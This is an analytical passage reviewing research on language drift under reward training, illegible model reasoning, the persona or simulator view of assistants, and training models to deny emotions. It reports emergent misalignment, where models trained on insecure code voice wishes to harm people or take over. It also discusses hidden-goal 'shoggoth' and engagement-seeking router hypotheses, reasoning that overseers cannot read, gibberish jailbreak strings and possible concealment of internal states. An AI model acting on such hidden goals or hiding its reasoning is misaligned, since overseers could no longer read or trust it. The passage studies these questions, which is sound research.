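The third theorem sounds the most worrying, since it seems to imply that better models must write more strangely. A small example shows why it doesn't. Suppose people answer a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and a model does so 99.9 per cent of the time. Counting only whether the answer is right, the drift is:

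0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.999) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 3.5 nats

The drift increases by about 1.4 nats each time the model's error rate falls by a factor of ten, so it grows without bound as the error rate approaches zero. But the model could drift this way while still writing exactly what people write, just by leaving out nearly all of the wrong solutions. Every response would be in plain English, and a reader would notice only that the model was good at the task.

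Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in the third theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that it still counts as language drift. On a problem that most people fail to solve, a model that reasoned like a typical person but answered correctly would be attaching right answers to wrong reasoning, so its words could no longer mean what they used to. That is true of such a model, but another model could reason correctly in ordinary words, using the kind of solution that people occasionally write. If one person in a million solved the problem, a model that wrote such solutions 99.9 per cent of the time would have a drift of about 6.9 nats without using any strange language.

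The accuracy lost to a cap may also be small. In the 40 per cent example, a limit of 3.5 nats would lower the model's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how steeply reward rises with drift in practice.

The definition can also miss language that is strange. If a model writes exactly like people half of the time and produces gibberish the other half, every human response is half as probable as it is among people, so the drift is at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. By this measure, the model has drifted much less than the one that answers correctly in plain English.

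This happens because the formula averages over what people write, so it mainly detects missing human responses. Averaging over what the model writes would reverse the result. The accurate model would never exceed 0.92 nats, however rare its errors became, and the gibberish would score very high. The reversed formula would be better suited to judging whether a model's language is non-human. With that formula, a high enough cap on drift would not reduce reward at all, so the third theorem would no longer hold in its present form.

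### The experiments on new tasks

The theorems don't establish when drift occurs, so Sullivan and Koller also trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, with five runs for each method. They expected drift only when a model had to discover a new skill, not when it could already do the task and only needed to do it more reliably.

The base models tended to answer and then generate further problems, which lowered their scores because only the last answer counted. The column for performance before training therefore combines first and last answers.

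| Model | Correct before training | After RLVR | After supervised training | RLVR reasoning compared with supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | Harder to follow |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | Harder to follow |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | About the same |

The researchers measured how easy the reasoning was to follow by showing part of it to three other small models and having them guess the answer it was leading to. These models did not see the question, and a guess counted as successful if it matched the answer given by the model that produced the reasoning, even if that answer was wrong. The result fits the hypothesis, since Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop. The gap for the other two models remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of similar accuracy.

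But with only three models and one set of problems, anything else that sets Qwen apart could explain the pattern. The supervised runs also learned from step-by-step solutions written by people, which alone might make their reasoning easy to follow, even if the RLVR runs had not drifted. The readers also could not see the question, so they would struggle with reasoning that relied on it, such as "half of that is 12", which a pupil could follow with the problem in front of them.

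In Sullivan and Koller's example of drift, a Llama model confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. They see a shift in what the words refer to, but it could also be an ordinary mistake by a very small model.

### Illegible reasoning, and whom it addresses

Larger models have produced far stranger reasoning. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a sample from GPT-5 that the evaluation organisation METR found. It includes lines such as "But forging above", followed by stray quotation marks, and "Ear illusions." They also describe DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned. Its developers found that penalising mixed languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance.

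Sullivan and Koller regard this loss as consistent with their third theorem. The connection is loose, because the theorem would hold even if a model never mixed languages. They also recognise that mixing is weak evidence of non-human language, since bilingual people routinely do it.

"Ear illusions" is a better candidate. It may be noise, but a 2025 study by Jose, summarised by Sullivan and Koller, suggests that some text like this is useful. When Jose removed the illegible parts of models' reasoning, their performance fell considerably. Replacing those parts with other text of the same length would be a useful control, because a model might benefit from having more tokens, whatever they contain.

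If the text does have a use, it could be as a note to oneself, since a model reads what it has already written as it produces each new token. People also write notes for themselves that others often can't read. A mathematician's scrap paper, for example, would score badly in the guessing test. But the mathematician can usually explain it afterwards, and nobody has shown that a model could do the same for "Ear illusions."

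Biber and Conrad tie a register to a situation of use, and a conversation includes someone to talk to. Reasoning text involves no turn-taking and is addressed to nobody, so by Bell's account its writer would have no listener to adjust to. Even if it lies outside the human range, it is better described as a private notation than as a conversational register. Claudish does occur in conversations with users, but it stays close to the way programmers already write.

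A conversation in such a notation would need a second party that could read it, which is possible in principle. Sullivan and Koller cite two relevant studies. In 2018 work by Mordatch and Abbeel, simple programs that learned to cooperate from scratch invented codes, combining symbols somewhat as people combine words. In a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, language models with prompting alone compressed text into a form that people can't read but models still can.

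However, training for correct answers may not lead to a shared code. In another test, Sullivan and Koller had separately trained copies of the same model read one another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained by RLVR understood one another less well than copies trained on examples did. Each RLVR copy seems to have drifted in its own direction, so the copies would have to learn each other's new habits before they could converse in them.

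## What the evidence means for the simulator view and for training

Notation that only its writer can read is hard to explain under the simulator view, in which a learned character produces the text. It is hard to name a character who would write "Ear illusions." in the middle of a calculation. The view also seems to settle too easily whether a model can adopt a machine voice on request. If every character comes from human writing, then a model told to talk like a machine can only imitate machines that people have described, and we could conclude this without examining any of its replies.

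### From many characters to one Assistant

Beckmann and Butlin trace the view to a "simulators framework", which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022 and Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. It holds that a model is very unlike an individual agent but can play a wide range of characters, which are short-lived products of role-play.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested a small version of the idea with an invented encyclopedia. It has three kinds of author. One believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each of the 10,000 short articles has one author and doesn't say which kind. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text and then had it write new articles. About 31 per cent fitted a believer in A, 33 per cent fitted a believer in B, and 36 per cent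 fitted only an author who believes everything. A simple classifier identified the author's kind from the network's activations halfway through an article 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas set the activations to their average for A articles, the network wrote as a believer in A 89 per cent of the time.

The network had learned to write as one author at a time without being given any information about authors. The experiment is less informative about whether it could invent a new author, because an accidental blend of A and B would count as the work of an author who believes everything. But such authors already wrote a third of the training articles, so blends probably account for little of the 36 per cent.

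Real training text is far messier, but Andreas cites a similar result from a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. One number inside the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Fixing it at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

Beckmann and Butlin describe a newer version of the view, which they find in a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist and in the work of Marks and colleagues. In this version, one character matters more than the rest: a helpful Assistant shaped by post-training and system prompts. By default, the model predicts what this Assistant would do. The older version suggests that a robot voice is a role like any other, while the newer one suggests that it is more likely to be the Assistant imitating a robot. The newer version fits the factory robot that kept the internal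 features for validating users' emotions.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues call their version the persona selection model. A base model has learned many characters that the Assistant might turn out to be, some more probable than others. Each example in post-training then serves as evidence about which one it is. For any two candidates, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

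odds after an example = odds before it × (chance that the first character would reply this way ÷ chance that the second would)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest programmer is at first 100 times as probable as a saboteur, and that a saboteur is ten times as likely to slip a security hole into someone's code. After two examples of such code, the two characters are equally probable, and after a third, the saboteur is ten times as probable as the honest programmer.

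Marks and colleagues explain "emergent misalignment" in this way. Models trained to write insecure code have also expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples mentioned neither. When researchers changed the requests in the same examples so that the user asked for insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting, the broader misalignment did not appear. An honest programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the examples were no longer evidence of dishonesty.

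The theory claims less than its name suggests. Marks and colleagues allow that post-training can teach new skills, that the Assistant may differ between contexts, and that a model can stop playing it altogether. For example, when a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of a Python program, apparently because it took the message for part of a script and continued it.

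### What might stand behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. At one end of the range of positions they consider, the model is like an operating system. It runs the simulation neutrally and doesn't control the Assistant for ends of its own.

The "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature from horror fiction, is at the other end of the range. On this view, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a character. It could therefore distort the Assistant to serve those goals, or stop playing it.

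An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between personas. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and then change to a livelier persona. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it.

One experiment counts against the strictest version of the view that the model is a neutral engine. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss decides between two tasks, one that the model prefers and one that it avoids. In one version, the model gave the coin result that led to the preferred task a probability of 88 per cent and the other result 1 per cent. The base model typically gave each about half. Pure prediction would not favour either result, and the model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. However,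 this doesn't establish that the model has goals of its own, because the Assistant's preferences may have affected other text the model writes.

Marks and colleagues do not apply these positions to registers, but each has consequences for them.

| Position | A machine voice on request | Language that has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral engine | Imitates machines and documents in the training text, perhaps with traces of the Assistant | A failed simulation, or working notes that are nobody's speech |
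| Router | The same within a passage, but the persona may change where training rewarded a change | Each passage still resembles some persona |
| Shoggoth | The same in ordinary use, but the model could abandon it | Possibly the model's own notation, serving goals that no persona has |

All three positions predict the same text for a short reply in a robot voice, so experiments that collect such replies can't distinguish between them. A long conversation might. If a model playing a cold robot became affectionate whenever the user was about to leave, and did so more after training for engagement, that would suggest a router.

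Unreadable text is harder to interpret. Even if "Ear illusions." helped a model reach the right answer, this would not support the shoggoth view, because reaching the right answer is also the Assistant's aim. The text would support that view only if it served an aim that no persona has. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory predicts readable reasoning. If a model treats its reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, the reasoning should stay readable, but a model may instead treat it as mere computation, which need not be readable.

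In the comments on Marks and colleagues' post, a reader suggests that heavy training with rewards could gradually distort the Assistant without switching it to another character. A reply compares this to the forelimbs of mammals. A bat's wing and a human arm evolved from the same bones but do different things, and a future assistant might similarly descend from a human character without resembling any human character. Claudish, which grew out of programmers' English, could be a mild case of this change in language.

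### From human writing to a human register

The argument that a machine voice must be human can be set out in three steps:

1. A model's repertoire of characters and registers comes from human writing.
2. An instruction selects from this repertoire and adds nothing to it.
3. So a register that a model adopts on instruction is a human register.

The repertoire does not come entirely from human writing. Andreas notes that training text also includes the output of automated processes that have no intentions. Marks and colleagues show that a model can learn to produce such text. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" with the settings of a Jupyter notebook, a file that combines code and text. People designed the format, but software writes the settings when someone saves the file. Logs are also partly automated, since the program adds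 times and addresses to the programmer's words.

Such text offers little guidance for a conversation. Earlier chatbots are a more serious exception, because they do converse. Marks and colleagues think that information about them already shapes current assistants, and that each generation may add to a concept of an AI assistant that the next can use. A model told to sound like an AI can therefore imitate a register found mainly in the output of other models. That register began with human prose and human raters, but after several rounds of copying it could differ noticeably from both. Researchers could measure the difference by applying Nieth and colleagues' 67 features to successive generations of one developer's models.

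The claim that an instruction only selects from what the model has already learned has better support. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The description was enough presumably because the model already knew German. A description could hardly have supplied the vocabulary of an unrecorded language.

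Selection can still produce something new when an instruction combines several registers. Twenty registers make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and people have used only some of these. A user could ask for a shipping forecast with a call centre's apologies and a judge's citations of precedent. Each ingredient would be human, but the proportions of linguistic features in the forecast might match no existing text, so the third step doesn't follow from the other two. This is a weak kind of non-human register, because a reader could name the ingredients and would probably take the result for parody, which is itself a human genre.

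Post-training can enlarge a model's repertoire before the model is given any instruction. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which under 1 per cent of the internal features were specific to the post-trained model. In this and earlier work, such features often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions or the markers that separate turns in a chat. Because these all relate to conversation, even a few such features could noticeably affect it. It is not known whether they extend the Assistant or were learned from scratch.

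Evidence on whether models can learn new skills in general is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were uncommon in their training text, and another in which small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Learning a new register is more like learning a cipher than learning to solve chess puzzles. If models find an unfamiliar code hard to learn even with training, a sentence in a prompt is unlikely to give them a new register.

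The argument is therefore a good reason to expect that a register the model adopts on instruction will be human, though it doesn't prove that it must be. The reason is weaker for training with rewards, where nobody gives the model a description to match.

### Whether failed simulation explains too much

The theory also has to explain behaviour that resembles no character. Marks and colleagues compare such behaviour to a character in a novel stating that water boils at 50 °C. The novelist may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right figure, or may be using the digits to send readers a secret message. Only the secret message would count against the theory, because in the other two cases the line is still the novelist's best attempt at the character.

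Marks and colleagues attribute most strange errors, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to a lack of knowledge. Other failures look more like malfunctions in the model. For example, an automated search can find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare this to getting a novelist drunk, which spoils the character without replacing it.

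Such explanations can be stretched to fit almost any odd behaviour. The secret message suggests a stricter test for whether a behaviour counts against the theory. The behaviour would have to recur in a model that could avoid it, and achieve something the Assistant has no reason to want. Harmless oddities of style would never meet this standard, so they count little against the theory.

A critic in the same discussion objects more broadly that much of the evidence would have fit the theory whatever the result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. The critic argues that if models trained on such code had remained friendly, the theory's supporters could have counted that as a success too. Surprising predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence.

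Someone who appears to be one of the post's authors replies that the training examples look egregious, with security holes inserted for no apparent reason. A friendly model would not have supported the theory, though it would not have been strong evidence against it. The critic answers that ordinary programmers do such things every day, for example by giving every user full access to a file to get rid of an error message. The critic admits that the old bird names are harder to explain this way, since few people use them today.

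In terms of Bayes' rule, the disagreement is about how much likelier a malicious programmer is to write the examples than a careless one. The rarity of malicious programmers matters less than the critic suggests, because a long run of examples from one character soon outweighs it, as in the earlier example with invented numbers. But if careless programmers write the same code just as often, no number of examples will favour malice. Anyone who sets this likelihood ratio after the experiment can choose one that fits the result.

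But researchers could estimate the ratio beforehand by giving a base model a description of a malicious programmer, then of a careless one, and comparing how probable it makes the training examples after each. They could then use the theory to make a numerical prediction.

### Training a model to deny its emotions

One piece of advice from Marks and colleagues is already a prediction and bears directly on human-like cues. AI assistants often express emotions, such as frustration with a difficult task. Developers could train them to deny having emotions and to express as few as possible. Developers could instead train assistants to express the emotions users like best, interfere as little as possible, or teach a stock answer to questions about emotions.

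Marks and colleagues don't know which option is best, but they think it is risky to train a model to deny having emotions. If a warm man insisted that he had no emotions, most people would suspect him of hiding them. A model that has learned from human writing may draw the same conclusion about the Assistant. Training meant to remove a misleading cue would then have taught the model to play a less honest character. Constant eagerness carries a similar risk, since an assistant that is cheerful with abusive users may seem to be lying about its frustration.

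By Bayes' rule, this prediction depends on how the assistant behaves apart from its denials. Training on denials makes an openly emotional character improbable, but it doesn't distinguish a character who hides emotions from one who has none, because both would issue the same denials. Suppose these two characters start out equally probable, and the one who hides emotions is 1.5 times as likely as the other to give each warm reply. After ten warm replies, the character who hides emotions is about 58 times as probable as the other.

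If this is right, the danger comes from denying feelings in a warm voice. A cold assistant gives less reason to suspect hidden feelings, so a consistent machine register might make both the model and readers more likely to treat a denial as true. Fiction includes some characters who really lack emotions, but it also often includes robots that turn out to have them.

### Why a style instruction is different

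An instruction to write impersonally differs from this training because a model can follow it by leaving emotions out, without denying them. A model that writes "The test fails." has not claimed anything about whether anyone minds. Marks and colleagues make a similar distinction for confidential system prompts, preferring an assistant that declines to disclose the prompt to one that denies having it.

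When a model follows a system prompt, the instruction also explains the behaviour, just as a client's request explains why a novelist writes a flat technical manual that reveals nothing about her emotional life. By the logic of inoculation prompting, even a denial of feelings should then be only weak evidence about the Assistant's character, so the statement in Miller's prompt that the system has no feelings is probably harmless. If a developer trained a model on the replies without the prompt, there would no longer be an instruction to explain them.

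Training on cold replies did little or no harm to accuracy in the study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. But those replies omitted emotions rather than denying them, and the tests measured wrong answers, not concealment.

### How far anyone has tested the prediction

Marks and colleagues cite no experiment in which training a model to deny emotions made it more deceptive. Several studies come close to testing this, but their results are mixed.

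*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) looked at internal features of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model nearly always said that it was conscious when the researchers weakened features associated with deception and role-play, and mostly stopped when they strengthened them. The labels may not describe very well what the features do, which would weaken the obvious interpretation that the model represents its denials as a kind of lie. One of the features concerns staying in a role by concealing that one is artificial. Weakening it should make a model more open about being a machine, so it is odd that this would lead the model to claim consciousness.

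*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) suggests a different explanation for such claims. A model may reuse the way people describe themselves without representing this as a performance, so a deception feature would have no pretence to detect. The paper also cites a finding that safety training makes models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects. That looks more like a character who is sceptical about minds in general than one who is hiding something. However, safety training covers much more than emotions, so the denials may not be the cause of this effect.

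*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured how often 115 models deny having consciousness or preferences. Models prone to denial avoided the vocabulary of consciousness, but when they could choose a subject for creative writing, they tended towards related themes such as erasure and in-between spaces. The paper concludes that training has suppressed the vocabulary but not the attraction to the subject. But it compares existing models, which differ in far more than their training on denial. Such themes may also be common in chatbot fiction generally.

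*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the study closest to a training experiment, tested the opposite change. It trained five models to affirm that they have internal states instead of denying it, then tested whether they could detect concepts inserted into their activations. Four of the five improved after training to affirm internal states directly, and all five improved after training to affirm a functional equivalent. The habit of denial had apparently been suppressing some accurate reports. However, a model that fails to report something is not necessarily lying, and the experiment did not measure dishonesty on other subjects.

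The evidence is firmer that emotion concepts affect what a model does, whether or not it mentions them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and averaged the activations for each emotion to get a direction for it. They then had the model choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity by its wins and losses, as chess players are rated. Adding the "blissful" direction to the activations for an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. For comparison, being trusted with something important, which the model liked, scored 2,465, and formatting tables scored 1,374.

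Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything. The directions reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, not a lasting mood of the Assistant. But if these emotion concepts influence the model's choices, training it only to avoid emotion words could leave that influence in place, and users and developers would lose a visible sign of it.

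Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could train copies of one model to deny emotions, leave them unmentioned, or give an honest stock answer about uncertainty, with a warm and a cold version of each. They could then check how often each copy lies about unrelated matters, such as whether it ran a test. If the prediction is right, the warm copy that denies emotions should lie most. If all the copies are equally honest, denying emotions is weaker evidence of dishonesty in models than in people.

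### Relying less on human models

Marks and colleagues accept that assistants are human-like and advise developers to ask what kind of person would give a particular reply. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, think the field depends too much on comparisons with people. But both groups agree that training that appeals to human values and feelings can bring in other human habits, such as showing empathy when it gets in the way, and that it may be hard to teach one habit without the rest. Marks and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the character carefully. Ibrahim and Cheng conclude that developers should also look for methods that need no character.

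For training, they suggest that developers could write separate standards for separate roles, such as teacher and assistant, in place of general moral ideals. Developers could also borrow from control theory, which engineers use to keep a system's output within set limits. This works well for a quantity such as temperature, which a sensor can measure, but it is less clear how to detect bad advice about a friend's silence.

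The suggestions about interfaces are more practical for anyone who wants fewer human cues. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend replacing open conversation with structured inputs and guided steps for some uses. A form for booking a flight can work without "I" or a denial of feelings. It also removes the flow of conversation, a human cue that remains when only certain words are banned. However, a form can handle only the requests its designer foresaw.

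Ibrahim and Cheng want these methods used alongside human-like ones. They also don't reject the simulator view, and they recommend Andreas's agent models and Shanahan and colleagues' idea of role-play as metaphors that capture how language models differ from people. They argue for a position but don't test whether an assistant built on their suggestions would be more honest or more useful.

### Writing new characters into the training data

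Marks and colleagues would rather give models better characters to imitate. A new assistant learns early in post-training that it is an AI, and many of the AIs in its training text are villains. They propose adding stories and descriptions of admirable AI systems to that text. By their account, a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues found that training on more descriptions of well-behaved AI made assistants behave better, while more descriptions of badly behaved AI made them behave worse.

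This matters most for traits that few existing characters have, such as being at ease with being switched off or being unsure about one's own nature. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it should have, is partly an attempt to create such a character. Marks and colleagues would treat stock answers about emotions similarly, in that developers could first teach the model, through ordinary documents, that they train assistants to answer this way. The answers would then have a known and innocent explanation, much as an instruction explains an impersonal style.

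The same method could produce a machine register and a character that fits it. Developers could write many conversations in which an AI system speaks impersonally, states what it does and doesn't know about itself, and leaves a task to another copy without regret. Its words might still come from human technical prose, but some of its choices would be unlike any person's. Within the simulator view, this seems the most promising way to give a speaker a non-human disposition, although people would have designed it.

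Some doubt that characters will remain a good guide to AI behavior. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that training can select traits such as helpfulness fairly easily, but calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior. Marks and colleagues also think persona theory could become less useful, for instance if developers train models to run hundreds of factories from sensor readings, a job no character in the training text has done. In early 2026, they had not noticed its predictions getting worse, even though post-training had grown substantially during the previous year.

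Adding new characters to the training data would also make the theory harder to test, because the evidence against it would be behaviour unlike that of any known character. If developers add a character such as an AI that calmly abandons conversations, an assistant that does the same is only imitating that character. To keep the test meaningful, developers would have to list the added characters publicly before anyone looked for behaviour that no character explains.
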